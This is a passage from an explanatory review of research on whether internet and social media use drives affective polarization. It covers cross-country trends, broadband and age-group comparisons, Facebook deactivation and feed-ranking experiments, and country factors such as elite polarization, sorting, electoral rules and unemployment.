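- **Internet use grew at nearly the same rate everywhere.** Ranking the countries turns small differences in growth into places from first to twelfth, even though the fastest growth was only a quarter faster than the slowest.

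Boxell and colleagues warn that it is difficult to draw firm conclusions from twelve countries, partly because the possible causes tend to move together. They were less cautious in the abstract of their January 2020 working paper, which covered nine countries. There they wrote that their findings fit changes more distinctive to the United States, such as partisan cable news, better than explanations such as the emergence of the internet. The abstract of the published version does not include this claim.

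### Why a common effect is invisible

Adding more countries would help with the statistical problem, but it would still not reveal an effect common to all of them. Suppose that a technology adds 6 points to polarization in two countries, while other causes add 20 points in country A and remove 15 in country B:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Other causes | +20 | −15 |
| Technology | +6 | +6 |
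| Observed change | +26 | −9 |

The technology raises polarization by the same amount in country A and country B, even though polarization rises steeply overall in A and falls in B. The two countries would end up 35 points further apart whether the technology added 6 points to both, 60 or none, so this divergence can't show whether it had an effect.

The divergence does show that technology alone does not determine the outcome and that other causes have large effects. In the example, those effects differ by 35 points between the two countries. In the real data, the American trend after 2000 was 11.7 points per decade higher than the German one, and an effect that is the same in both countries cannot explain any of that gap. Something else about the two countries must differ, although it could work partly by changing how the technology affects people.

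If the entire American rise after 2000, about 9 points per decade, came from an effect that was the same everywhere, other causes must have reduced polarization by about 9 points per decade in Norway and 12 in Germany. This is possible, but it would be quite a coincidence for other causes to have offset such a large effect in both countries.

A smaller effect of the internet, common to all countries, is easier to believe. Polarization was already falling before 2000, by 3.0 points per decade in Norway and 4.6 in Germany. If those declines had continued, a common effect of 2 to 3 points per decade would have roughly produced the trends that Boxell and colleagues found afterward. The estimates are too uncertain to show that this happened. Still, the comparison between countries is much stronger evidence against the claim that the internet explains most of American polarization than against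 the claim that it made every country somewhat more polarized.

### Comparing people within one country

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by comparing people in the same country who differ in how much they use the internet. These people have the same president, elections and economy, so differences between countries can't distort the result.

Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017) compared American age groups in *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization*. They combined eight existing measures of polarization into one index and followed it from 1996 to 2016. Young Americans used the internet and social media far more than old ones, so if these were the main cause, polarization should have grown most among the young. Instead, it grew more among people over 65 than among those aged 18 to 39, on the overall index and seven of the eight measures.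 A simple model based on the differences between age groups implied that the internet explained only a small share of the growth.

This is better evidence than the comparison of countries, because internet use differed greatly between young and old but hardly at all among the twelve countries. It also counts against the view that polarization comes mainly from people's own time on social media.

But the age comparison has a similar weakness, because it can miss the internet's indirect effects on people who don't use it. Social media might make young people angrier, and they might pass that anger on to their grandparents. Or politicians might become more extreme to win attention online, and older people might then see them on television. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro accepted that such spillovers would increase the internet's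 possible role, but argued that they would have to be quite large compared with the direct effect for the internet to be the main driver of polarization.

The answer depends on how large the direct effect is. If spending time online barely changes the user, the spillovers to other people would have to be many times larger than the direct effect to matter much. That is possible, since a few thousand activists and journalists on Twitter could influence how a party behaves, and the party's behavior reaches everyone.

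Older people could also react more strongly to what they see online, even if they use the internet less. The model would not capture this because it assumes that the same increase in use has the same effect on everybody. Shapiro told Brown University (2017) that the findings "don't rule out that the internet has played some role".

Tom Cunningham, an economist who used to work at Facebook and Twitter, reached a similar view by different reasoning. In *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, he argues that social media probably does not account for most of the growth in American polarization. He gives three main reasons. Polarization had been growing for 20 years before social media arrived, and much of the growth since 2014 was among people without internet access. A lot of partisan argument still spreads through cable television and talk radio. Other countries have not seen a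 similar rise.

The last reason is the weakest, because of the common effect problem. The timing is more persuasive, and the figures from Boxell and colleagues allow a rough check. American polarization rose by 28.9 points between 1978 and 2020. If it had kept rising at its pre-2000 rate, it would have risen by about 13 points less. So even if social media caused all of the acceleration, including the part before Facebook existed, it would account for a little less than half of the total rise. That would still be a very large effect, but the calculation assumes that the older causes would have continued at the same pace, which nobody can know.

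### Comparing places that went online at different times

Researchers can also compare places instead of age groups. Some places got fast internet earlier than others for reasons that had little to do with politics, so researchers can check whether polarization rose there first.

Yphtach Lelkes, Gaurav Sood and Shanto Iyengar took this approach in the United States. Companies need permission to lay broadband cables along roads and on other land, and states have different right-of-way regulations for granting it. Stricter rules make networks slower and more expensive to build. According to PoliSciData's *How Broadband Boosts Partisan Hostility*, the researchers combined these state rules with county-level figures on broadband use and surveys from 2004 to 2008. They found that broadband access made people more hostile toward the other party, and that this held across different levels of interest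 in politics.

The advantage of this design is that nobody chooses where to live because of the rules for laying cables. Researchers who simply compared people with and without broadband might mistake the effects of income or education for the effects of the internet. However, the design works only if the rules affect hostility through broadband alone. If states with permissive rules were also becoming more hostile for an unrelated reason, such as a change in their economies, the analysis would wrongly attribute that hostility to broadband.

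The study is also mostly about what people did with broadband before social media dominated their time online, such as reading political websites and blogs. Facebook opened to the general public in 2006, and few Americans used Twitter in 2008. The study gives some reason to think that fast internet access made Americans more partisan, but it can't show what social media did later.

The broadband study and the age study can both be right, even though they seem to conflict. Broadband could have increased hostility while other causes increased it more, especially among the old. The two designs also treat spillovers differently. If a young man with broadband makes his grandmother angrier, and she lives in the same county, her anger adds to the estimated effect of broadband in the county comparison but looks like evidence against the internet as a cause in the age comparison. Neither design can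 detect spillovers that reach the whole country, such as when a president behaves differently because of what is popular online.

Researchers can use the spread of mobile internet in a similar way. Phone companies upgrade their networks district by district, so researchers can compare changes in places that have just gained coverage with changes in places that are still waiting. For example, if hostility rises by 5 points in the first group and by 3 points in the second, the estimated effect of coverage is 2 points. The estimate is reliable only if the two groups would have changed at the same rate without the new coverage. That may not be true, because companies have commercial reasons to upgrade rich and crowded places first, and politics in cities may already be changing faster than in the countryside.

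VoxDev's *Political polarisation*, a review drawing on 2025 work by Larreguy and Raffler, reports that several studies link internet access to greater polarization. Some of these studies use events such as the arrival of infrastructure, while others only compare people at one point in time. The review also notes that internet use and polarization have both risen around the world over the past two decades. We would expect this if internet use had a common effect across countries, but many other things have risen over the same period.

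### Established and newer democracies

The broadest summary of this research is *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* by Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues (2022). They searched for studies up to September 2021 and found 496 on how digital media relates to politics. For the ten most studied outcomes, such as trust, voting and polarization, they recorded 354 results and classified each as good for democracy, bad for it or neither.

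In most of the results on polarization, people who used digital media more were more polarized, and this was true for several kinds of digital media. Heavier use was also mostly associated with less trust, more populism and more hate. But it was mostly associated with more political participation, and it tended to be associated with more political knowledge.

Nearly all of this evidence is correlational, so it could simply reflect polarized people spending more time reading about politics online. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues therefore looked separately at 24 studies that could support causal conclusions. The results were largely similar. In established democracies, both social media and internet use in general increased polarization, although a few field experiments found no effect or a decrease.

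The good effects appeared mostly in newer democracies in South America, Africa and South Asia, and the bad ones mainly in established democracies in Europe and the United States. One explanation is that the internet does more good where people previously had little access to independent news. In a country with a censored press, a smartphone may be the only way to learn that a minister has been stealing, while someone in Denmark could already read about it in a newspaper.

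The contrast may be partly a matter of interpretation. Some studies in Asian countries with authoritarian governments found that unrestricted internet access lowered trust in the political system, and one in Malaysia found that the internet reduced support for an authoritarian, populist government. A loss of trust that would seem harmful in Sweden could seem like progress in a dictatorship. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues left readers to decide whether the effects found by causal studies in authoritarian countries were good or bad. They also note that few researchers have studied harmful effects under authoritarian governments, so the evidence on how good and bad effects vary between countries has large gaps.

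The review has more general limitations:

- It counts the direction of each result but not its size. Ten studies that each found a tiny increase in polarization would count for more than one that found a large decrease.
- It found surprisingly few studies with no effect, perhaps because researchers often leave such results unpublished. The reviewers asked for unpublished work through large mailing lists and received nothing suitable.
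- Only 13 of the 354 results came from studies whose authors had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out the most striking result afterward.
- The United States is heavily overrepresented, and the reviewers complain that authors of American studies often do not mention that their findings might not apply elsewhere.

The review is good evidence that digital media and polarization tend to go together in established democracies, but weaker evidence that one causes the other. It doesn't show how much of the rise in polarization in any country comes from technology.

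Its most useful findings on amplification are that the same technology had different effects in different places. In Europe, reading right-leaning digital media increased votes for the far right, especially in the south. In northern Europe, using public broadcasters and other news sources with high journalistic standards seemed to soften the effect. In Russia, social media led to more xenophobic violence, but only in areas where nationalist feeling was already present. The effect was strongest for attacks by larger groups, which suggests that people were using social media to organize.

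*Social Media Use and Political Engagement in Polarized Times*, a study of 27 democracies, similarly found that the link between social media use and political engagement depended on the country. It combined surveys of 43,225 people with expert ratings of how polarized each country was. In countries with high affective polarization, people who used social media for political information were more likely to vote and take part in politics than people who didn't, but less satisfied with democracy. In countries with low affective polarization, people who used it this way thought better of their democracy. How far the public disagreed about policy made little difference. But each person was interviewed only once, between 2017 and 2020, so the surveys can't show whether social media made people dissatisfied or dissatisfied people turned to social media. The study also did not test whether social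 media made anyone more hostile to other parties.

The Russian case is the closest of these to amplification, because social media made violence worse only where hostility already existed. But social media may not affect dislike of a rival party in the same way as violence against ethnic minorities.

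## What happens when people's social media is changed by experiment?

When researchers change people's social media, political hostility usually changes very little. Americans who left Facebook became at most slightly less hostile toward the other party, and some Bosnians who left became colder toward other ethnic groups. Showing people fewer hostile posts does seem to make them feel slightly warmer toward the other party.

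These experiments have a big advantage over comparisons of age groups, or of places that got broadband at different times, because they assign changes in people's social media at random. But each experiment changes it for a few thousand people while millions of others use it as before, so it can miss much of what social media has done to a country as a whole.

### Leaving Facebook in the United States

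In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues randomly assigned 2,897 American Facebook users either to keep using Facebook or to be paid to deactivate their accounts for a month before the 2018 midterm elections. The people who deactivated knew less about recent news. Ideological polarization, the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' positions on policy, was 0.10 SD lower among them. Affective polarization was 0.06 SD lower, but that difference could have been due to chance.

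Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, ran a much larger version with Meta, which owns both platforms. Meta could not block the results, and the academics had the final say on the analysis. The sample included 19,857 people who used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day and 15,585 who used Instagram that much. The researchers randomly assigned 27 percent of them to earn $150 for staying off the platform for the six weeks before the election. The rest earned $25 for staying off for only the first of those weeks, so the experiment measures the effect of five extra weeks away.

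The researchers measured affective polarization by asking people how favorably they saw each party's supporters and candidates, and how smart they thought each side was. Affective polarization fell by 0.031 SD among people who left Facebook, with a 95 percent interval from a fall of 0.062 SD to almost exactly zero. The result did not meet the researchers' threshold for significance, which they had made stricter because some of the many outcomes they were testing would look significant by chance. The estimate for Instagram was almost the same, a fall of 0.030 SD. For ideological polarization, the intervals rule out changes of more than 0.04 SD in either direction.

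Allcott and colleagues compare these figures with the growth of affective polarization in the United States, which averaged 0.021 SD per year after 1978. If the Facebook estimate is right, leaving the platform for five weeks reduced affective polarization by about as much as it grew in a year and a half.

The people who left Facebook still saw plenty of politics. They spent about 11 more minutes a day on other social media and news apps, and they reported getting political information only about 4 percent less often than everyone else. The experiment therefore shows what happens when people lose Facebook during a presidential campaign they can still follow elsewhere. The researchers suggest this could be why ideological polarization fell in 2018 but not in 2020.

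The participants were also unusual. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and fewer than one in 500 were in the main sample. Anyone unwilling to give up Facebook for $150 stayed out, and Facebook may affect those people most.

A later experiment, described in Zengin's *Stop Blaming Social Media for Everything*, similarly found little evidence that Facebook as a whole does dramatic damage to society. The researchers paid half of the 4,971 American participants to leave Facebook for the two weeks before the 2024 presidential election.

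### Leaving Facebook in France, Bosnia and Cyprus

*Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* (Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar experiment with 2,246 French voters during the 2022 presidential election. The researchers offered half the voters €80 to deactivate Facebook until the day after the final round, then asked everyone to rate political parties, ideological groups and French citizens with and without an immigrant background. Leaving Facebook barely changed any of the gaps between how people rated their own side and the other side.

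Partway through the French experiment, only a little over a third of the people who were supposed to have left Facebook said they had not checked their feed at all. Some may have misunderstood the question, since the survey firm was checking whether accounts were active. But if many people kept looking at Facebook, the experiment would understate the effect of leaving it.

In Bosnia and Herzegovina, leaving Facebook seems to have made people more hostile. In *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting*, Asimovic, Nagler and colleagues (2021) had some users deactivate their accounts for one week in July 2019. That week included the anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide, in which Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 8,000 Bosniak men and boys in 1995. Discussion of the war intensifies around that date every year, both online and offline. The researchers had predicted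 that users who left Facebook would feel warmer toward other ethnic groups.

Instead, people who left Facebook had lower regard for other ethnic groups than people who stayed, by 0.24 SD. This measure combined a feeling thermometer with questions on topics such as willingness to cooperate. Only 353 people completed the study, so the interval is wide, from about 0.03 to 0.45 SD. Dropout was also higher in the group that had to leave Facebook, where 92 people failed to confirm in time that they would take part after learning their assignment, compared with 64 in the other group. If the dropouts were mostly people with many online friends from other ethnic groups, those who remained would show lower regard even if leaving Facebook had no effect. The researchers found no such imbalance in the characteristics they could check.

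The researchers looked for an explanation in how people spent the extra time. Those who left Facebook reported seeing more of their friends and family. In a town where nearly everyone is Serb or nearly everyone is Bosniak, that usually means more time with people from the same ethnic group, in a week when the war is on everyone's mind. The researchers then used census data to compare participants from more and less ethnically mixed towns. Leaving Facebook lowered regard for other groups in the less mixed towns and had no effect in the more mixed ones. But they thought of this analysis only after seeing their surprising result, and they advise caution in interpreting it.

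Three of the same researchers repeated the experiment in Cyprus, which is also ethnically divided. In *Replicating the Effects of Facebook Deactivation in an Ethnically Polarized Setting*, Ašimović, Nagler and Tucker (2023) found no overall effect. The effect again depended on how mixed people's offline networks were, but only among those who took part in 2021. This makes the Bosnian explanation somewhat more credible, although a pattern that appears in only part of a sample could easily be a coincidence.

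Arceneaux and colleagues combined their French results with those of earlier Facebook experiments and found an average effect on polarization of about zero. That average includes hostility between American parties, which may have fallen slightly, and hostility between Bosnian ethnic groups, which seems to have risen, so it is a poor guide to what leaving Facebook would do in any particular country.

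### WhatsApp

In much of the world, people get political rumors from WhatsApp, a messaging app without a ranked feed of posts. *Deactivation Experiment*, a page of research summaries from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, describes an experiment in Brazil in the weeks before the 2022 presidential election. The researchers reduced people's exposure to images, videos and audio messages on WhatsApp, which often spread misinformation. Participants then recalled fewer false rumors. But they were no better at telling true claims from false ones, and polarization did not change significantly.

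In *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections*, Majumdar, Ventura and colleagues (2025) took this approach to India, South Africa and Brazil, which all held elections in 2024. In their design, some people spend less time on WhatsApp and others avoid its images, videos and audio. Comparing the two groups can help show whether any effect comes from time spent on the app or from what people see there.

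### Changing the feed

Leaving Facebook removes birthday photos along with political insults. Researchers who want to know whether the politics matters can change the feed instead.

Meta and outside academics ran several such experiments during the 2020 US election. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) reports one with 23,377 users. The researchers cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third. People saw more from the other side and less uncivil language, but neither their affective polarization nor seven other attitudes measurably changed.

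Other experiments in the series changed different parts of the feed. Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies* describes one that showed posts in chronological order, because some critics of ranking algorithms had hoped this would reduce polarization. Another removed reshared posts. Neither had a detectable effect on polarization. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports an experiment that removed political ads for six weeks from the feeds of randomly chosen people, in a sample of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. This had no detectable effect on polarization either, which is less surprising given that most of the presidential ads were aimed at a party's own supporters.

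These experiments were short compared with the years people had already spent on the platforms. They also took place around the 2020 election, when Meta was using emergency measures to limit misinformation and inflammatory posts. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues argued in a 2024 letter to *Science* that these measures made the ordinary feed look better than it usually was. If the feed was milder than usual, the experiments had less hostility to remove.

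Two later experiments targeted hostile posts more directly, and neither needed a platform's permission. The first, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), studied 1,256 American users of X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2024. Participants installed a browser extension that could rearrange their feed before they saw it. A language model gave each political post one point for each of eight attitudes it expressed, such as hostility toward the other party or support for political violence. Posts that scored at least 4 counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of the average feed.

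The study lasted ten days, and the extension changed no feeds for the first three. In one experiment, with 727 people, it then moved hostile posts far down the treated group's feeds, so that they saw 91 percent fewer of them than the comparison group. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that matched the user's own politics, so the treated group saw 23 percent more. Afterward, people who had seen less hostility rated supporters of the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on the feeling thermometer, and people who had seen more rated them 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that each change equals about three years of the long-run American trend.

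Each result only just passes the usual test of statistical significance. Together they are more convincing, because opposite treatments had opposite effects. Most participants said they hadn't noticed any change in their experience of X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. But the final survey came the day after the study ended, so it can't show whether the changes lasted. The effects on emotions seem to have faded quickly. People who saw fewer hostile posts reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but not in the final survey.

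Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer test with 9,386 Americans, from September 2024 to February 2025. Their browser extension changed the feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X, using one of five algorithms:

- One promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity.
- Another did the same but also demoted insults and outrage.
- A third replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans.
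- A fourth replaced them with posts that supporters of both parties would probably find valuable.
- The last added news from 95 credible outlets with a range of political leanings.

Across all five algorithms, affective polarization fell by 0.027 SD. The thermometer gap shrank by 1.5 points because people became warmer toward the other party and cooler toward their own. Two algorithms had statistically significant effects, the one that demoted insults and outrage (0.042 SD) and the one that added news (0.044 SD). The estimates for the other three were also reductions, but they were not statistically significant. Support for partisan violence and empathy for the other side did not change.

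This evidence is weaker than the headline number of participants suggests, because only 3,739 people answered the last survey, although Stray and colleagues found no sign that some algorithms drove away more people than others. They also tested ten main outcomes. If the algorithms had no effect and the outcomes were unrelated, there would be about a 40 percent chance of at least one significant result. They found three, which would be unusual by chance alone. The experiment may also understate what the algorithms could do, because the extension worked only on computers and people do most of their scrolling on phones.

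### Are the results really in conflict?

News reports tend to sort these studies into those that found an effect and those that didn't. But the American estimates are closer to each other than this suggests:

| Experiment | Duration | Change in affective polarization (SD) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving Facebook, 2018 | 1 month | −0.06 | No |
| Leaving Facebook, 2020 | 5 weeks | −0.031 | No |
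| Leaving Instagram, 2020 | 5 weeks | −0.030 | No |
| New feed algorithms, 2024–25 | Up to 6 months | −0.027 | Yes |

The smallest effect is the only statistically significant one. Whether a study found an effect depended more on its precision and the strictness of its significance threshold than on how much people's feelings changed. The studies addressed different questions, so their figures are not exactly comparable, but all are consistent with a reduction in hostility of a few hundredths of a standard deviation. Some are also consistent with no effect, and other experiments found no sign of change. For example, Stray and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gauthier and colleagues that switched X users between the algorithmic and chronological feeds and found no effect on affective polarization.

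If the figures in the table are about right, changing some of the posts in people's feeds had roughly the same effect as taking Facebook away entirely. One possible reason is that hostile posts cause most of the harm. Another is that people who leave a platform get political content from other sources, which people with an improved feed have no reason to seek out.

### Does the effect depend on the country?

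In Bosnia, which fought a war along ethnic lines in the 1990s, leaving Facebook made people more hostile on average. In Cyprus, it had no clear effect. If social media amplifies existing divisions, leaving it should reduce hostility most in the most divided societies, but the experiments don't show this pattern.

These experiments are a weak test of amplification across countries. The Bosnian study lasted one week, at the most emotional time of the year, and measured feelings about ethnic groups. The American ones lasted longer and measured feelings about parties. The French study is the most useful for comparing them because it measured both, and it found almost no effect on either. The difference between the French and American results for parties is too small to support any conclusion.

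The Bosnian results suggest that the effect of leaving Facebook may depend more on whom a user meets offline than on how divided the country is. Someone in an all-Serb village may meet more Bosniaks on Facebook than anywhere else, so leaving cuts off most of that contact. Someone who works in a mixed office and follows nationalist pages might become less hostile after leaving. If so, Facebook could make some people in a divided country more hostile and others less, and the average would hide both effects.

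*Testing the Casual Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe* (Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan for a much larger experiment, in which people in 23 countries would cut down their social media use for two weeks. After a pilot with 894 people in three countries, the researchers expected to recruit more than 8,000. They will measure attitudes toward other groups, exposure to online hostility, knowledge of the news and well-being. They will also test whether the effects depend on how rich, unequal and democratic a country is.

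The journal *Nature* accepted the study in principle before the main data collection began, so an unexciting result will not prevent publication. The researchers planned to collect data throughout 2026, and no results had appeared by early December. They have kept the pilot results secret to see how well academics and the public can predict the findings.

Even this experiment may not settle whether social media amplifies existing divisions. Its 8,000 participants across 23 countries average about 350 per country, almost exactly the size of the Bosnian study, whose interval was about 0.4 SD wide. An effect as small as the American ones would be undetectable in any single country. The three country characteristics that Rathje and colleagues chose to focus on also don't include how divided a country already is, which matters most for amplification. They will share the data publicly, so other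 researchers could test whether the effect depends on existing division.

### What these experiments cannot capture

In *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, Felton (2026) distinguishes the effect of one person quitting social media from the effect of a whole society taking it up. Felton writes about teenagers' mental health, but the distinction also applies to polarization.

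Suppose a person's hostility toward the other party depends on whether she uses a platform and on whether most other people do:

effect in an experiment = hostility (she uses it, most people use it) − hostility (she doesn't, most people do)

effect on society = hostility (she uses it, most people use it) − hostility (she doesn't, nobody does)

For example, a person's hostility might be 50 points if she uses the platform, 49 if she quits while everyone else stays, and 40 if the platform had never existed. An experiment that had her quit would find an effect of 1 point, but the platform's full effect would be 10, because it would add 9 points even if she didn't use it.

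Those points could come from the same kind of indirect effects that complicate the comparison of age groups. For example, politicians could become more extreme to win attention online, and newspapers could build stories around angry posts. In an experiment, people in both groups hear the same speeches and read the same newspapers, so these effects don't show up as a difference between the groups.

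The experiments give a rough idea of how large these indirect effects would have to be to explain the rise in polarization. If the American thermometer gap widened at its average rate since 2000, it grew by about 15 points, or 0.56 SD, between Facebook's launch and the 2020 election. If Facebook's direct effect is 0.03 SD, its indirect effects would have to be about 17 times as large to account for the whole rise. To account for a quarter of it, they would have to be three to four times as large, which is easier to believe. The indirect effects could also reduce polarization, for instance if a platform gives people in segregated towns their only contact with other groups.

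The direct effect may be larger than the experiments suggest. Felton points out that they measure the effect of quitting, usually after years of use, while the worry is about the effect of joining. Someone who has learned over ten years to despise the other party is unlikely to stop within five weeks of quitting. The experiments are also brief, and the effects of a longer absence could be larger or smaller.

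Stray and colleagues expect their algorithms to reduce polarization more if a platform used them for everyone, because politicians, journalists and others with large followings would have a reason to post more constructively. This is plausible, but an experiment that changes only what individual readers see can't test it.

Researchers could capture some of these effects by randomizing groups instead of individuals. Arceneaux and colleagues suggest having groups of friends leave together. Felton recommends trials that assign whole clusters to a treatment, and thinks these could also help researchers study widespread access to generative AI. If every user in some towns left a platform and every user in others stayed, the comparison would include the effects of what neighbors say to one another. But like the broadband comparisons, it would miss effects that reach the whole country.

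## Which features of a country go with rising polarization?

Affective polarization has risen fastest in countries where politicians have moved furthest apart. Boxell and colleagues compared each country's trend in affective polarization with its trends in inequality, trade, online news, the number of private 24-hour news channels, the share of residents born abroad, the nonwhite share of the population, partisan sorting and elite polarization. Only the correlation with elite polarization was statistically significant (p = 0.011). Chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about 1 percent of the time. The correlation with the nonwhite share narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.052).

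Testing eight features makes a chance result more likely. If none of them was related to polarization and the tests were independent, there would still be about an 8 percent chance that at least one would show a link as strong as the one for elite polarization. Other researchers have studied more countries and checked whether hostility within a country rises and falls as its circumstances change.

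Some features of a country rarely change. American electoral rules were much the same in 2020 as in 1978, so they might help explain why the United States is more polarized than the Netherlands, but they can't by themselves explain why it became more polarized.

### Politicians who move apart

When party leaders take positions further apart, voters have more to lose if the other side wins, and they may also think worse of that side. *How Ideology, Economics and Institutions Shape Affective Polarization in Democratic Polities* (Gidron, Adams and Horne) describes research suggesting that people who believe their opponents reject their core beliefs tend to see those opponents as bad people. It also cites experiments in which larger differences between candidates made Americans more hostile to the other party.

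The influence could also run from voters to politicians. A politician whose voters already hate the other party has a reason to attack it and little reason to compromise. Boxell and colleagues accept this but note that some of the growth in American elite polarization seems to have started with politicians. Their example is the South, where conservative white voters gradually left the Democrats for the Republicans after the civil rights era.

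The evidence from studies of more countries is mixed. Gidron and colleagues used about 75 election surveys from 20 Western democracies between 1996 and 2015 to measure how much partisans disliked other parties on a scale from 0 to 10. Dislike was only about 0.2 points higher in countries where the parties were unusually far apart on the left-right scale (one SD above average) than in countries where they were unusually close together (one SD below), a difference that could be due to chance. But *Ticking all the boxes?* (Harteveld, 2021), which covered 119 elections in 40 countries, found that people were more hostile at elections where their country's parties stood further apart.

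What parties disagree about may matter more than how far apart they are overall. In their later book, Gidron, Adams and Horne (2020) found that hostility was more intense where political elites clashed over cultural issues such as immigration and national identity. Parties that disagree about a tax rate can settle on a number in between, but compromise is harder when they disagree about who belongs to the nation. *Policy Disputes Raise Cross-Party Distrust; Immigration Drives the Cultural Effect*, a short summary of a later study involving the same three researchers, reports that policy disputes cause distrust between parties' supporters and that immigration drives the effect of cultural disputes.

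### Demographic change and sorting

Demographic change could make politics more hostile if people feel that their group is losing its place in society and expect one party to defend it. The correlation with the nonwhite share fits this idea. However, Boxell and colleagues found that polarization did not rise faster where the foreign-born share of the population grew faster. If anything, it rose more slowly, although that could be chance. So immigration alone doesn't seem to be enough to increase polarization. Race may matter more where it has become closely aligned with party, as in the United States.

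Mason (2015), in *I Disrespectfully Agree*, argued that debates about American polarization had confused hostility with disagreement over issues. As Americans' party and ideology came to match more closely, a process called partisan sorting, they became more attached to their party and angrier at the other one, even though their views on issues had not moved apart as much.

Harteveld describes two ways in which sorting by religion, income or region could have this effect. The first is that people transfer their other prejudices to politics. Someone who resents city dwellers, for example, will like the Greens less if most Green voters seem to live in cities. The second is that supporters of sorted parties belong to fewer of the same social groups. A churchgoer is less likely to see the other party's voters as strangers if she knows that half of her congregation votes for it. In the United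 States, white Christian Republicans are more hostile to Democrats than other Republicans with equally extreme political views are.

To test this elsewhere, Harteveld calculated how well people's income, education, region and religion each predict which party they identify with, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). A country's sorting score is the average of the four. When a country's score was one standard deviation higher, its affective polarization was 0.37 standard deviations higher (p = 0.013). Sorting by religion or region seemed to matter most.

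This relationship appeared only when Harteveld compared a country with itself at different elections. Countries with more sorting were not generally more polarized than countries with less. This could be because the score works better in some countries than in others, since it leaves out ethnicity, which many of the surveys did not record. The relationship also weakens somewhat, to p = 0.069, in a check that drops one country at a time.

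Hostility might also cause sorting, because people who despise a party may leave it or move away from its voters. In Harteveld's study of 8,205 Dutch people, interviewed repeatedly for up to ten years, those who came to resemble their party's typical supporter more closely also tended to become more hostile to other parties. The study doesn't rule out that hostility caused the sorting.

Boxell and colleagues tested only the match between party and ideology, and found a positive but statistically insignificant correlation with rising polarization. They had no comparable long-run data on religion or race. According to *The Rise of Affective Polarization*, researchers have lacked comparable measures of sorting by background and by opinion even in the United States, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

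### Electoral rules and coalition governments

Under winner-take-all rules, a party can govern alone with the support of less than half of the voters. Proportional rules give parties seats roughly in line with their votes, so they usually have to share power. Gidron and colleagues found that hostility was about half a point higher on the ten-point scale in countries where each district elects few representatives than in countries where each elects many. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and France, which elect one representative per district, all had above-average hostility.

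Winner-take-all rules may not be the cause. Gidron and colleagues note that countries with bitter divisions may have been more likely to choose such rules, although most of the countries they studied chose their rules before 1950. Leininger and colleagues cite contrary research that found more affective polarization in countries that share power more widely, perhaps because parties there draw on more distinct social groups.

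The evidence on coalitions is stronger because it compares pairs of parties within the same country. In 81 elections across 20 Western democracies between 1996 and 2017, supporters of a governing party disliked its coalition partners 0.87 points less on a ten-point scale than they disliked opposition parties with equally distant policies. This difference is larger than the 0.54-point increase in dislike that went with each additional standard deviation of policy distance between two parties.

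Leaders who govern together have a reason to stop insulting each other in public, so their voters hear fewer attacks. Parties that already get along are also more likely to form a coalition. But Leininger and colleagues point to a study in Israel in which people became more tolerant of another party when they thought a coalition with it was likely, so expecting a coalition may be enough to reduce hostility.

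### Unemployment and inequality

Gidron and colleagues found that higher unemployment went with more hostility, both across countries and within the same country over time. An increase in unemployment from 3.2 to 10.7 percent, or from one SD below average to one above, went with about half a point more dislike on the ten-point scale. In Greece, unemployment rose from 9.6 percent in 2009 to 24.4 percent in 2012, which would predict about one point more dislike. Dislike rose by 1.3 points, from 6.55 to 7.85. Greece was also going through a debt crisis and severe spending cuts, so unemployment may not explain the whole increase, but the overall pattern was similar without Greece, Spain and Portugal.

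Hostility was higher in more unequal countries. Within countries over time, the estimate pointed in the opposite direction and was not statistically significant. Inequality changes slowly, so 20 years of surveys may not be enough to detect an effect, but Boxell and colleagues found no relationship over four decades either.

Their main comparison did not include unemployment, so their results don't contradict the finding about it. Unemployment rises and falls with the economy, so it could make people angrier during a recession without explaining a trend that lasts for decades. American unemployment fell from nearly 10 percent in 2010 to under 4 percent in 2019, but Americans' hostility to the other party kept growing.

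### News media

Partisan television could make viewers more hostile by showing them the worst of the other side every evening. Gidron and colleagues list the conservative media led by Fox News among the causes of hostility that may be specific to the United States.

Boxell and colleagues found that polarization tended to rise faster where the number of private 24-hour news channels grew faster, but the correlation was not statistically significant. Their measure ignores what the channels broadcast, so one that repeats headlines and stock prices all day counts as much as Fox News. This makes it a weak test of partisan television. American polarization was also already rising when Fox News launched in 1996, which limits how much of the rise cable news can explain.

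Public broadcasters could reduce polarization by giving people of all parties the same account of the news. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues' review found signs of this in northern Europe. But countries with strong public broadcasters also tend to have proportional elections, coalition governments and less inequality, so it is hard to tell which of these matters.

### Radical right parties

Radical right parties attract more dislike than their policies alone would predict. In the 81 elections mentioned earlier, people rated these parties about 1.5 points lower on the ten-point scale than other parties with equally distant positions on the economy and culture. This gap was about the same in 1996–2006 as in 2007–2017, even though several radical right parties had joined governments by then. Radical right supporters also disliked other parties more than usual, but only by 0.3 to 0.5 points.

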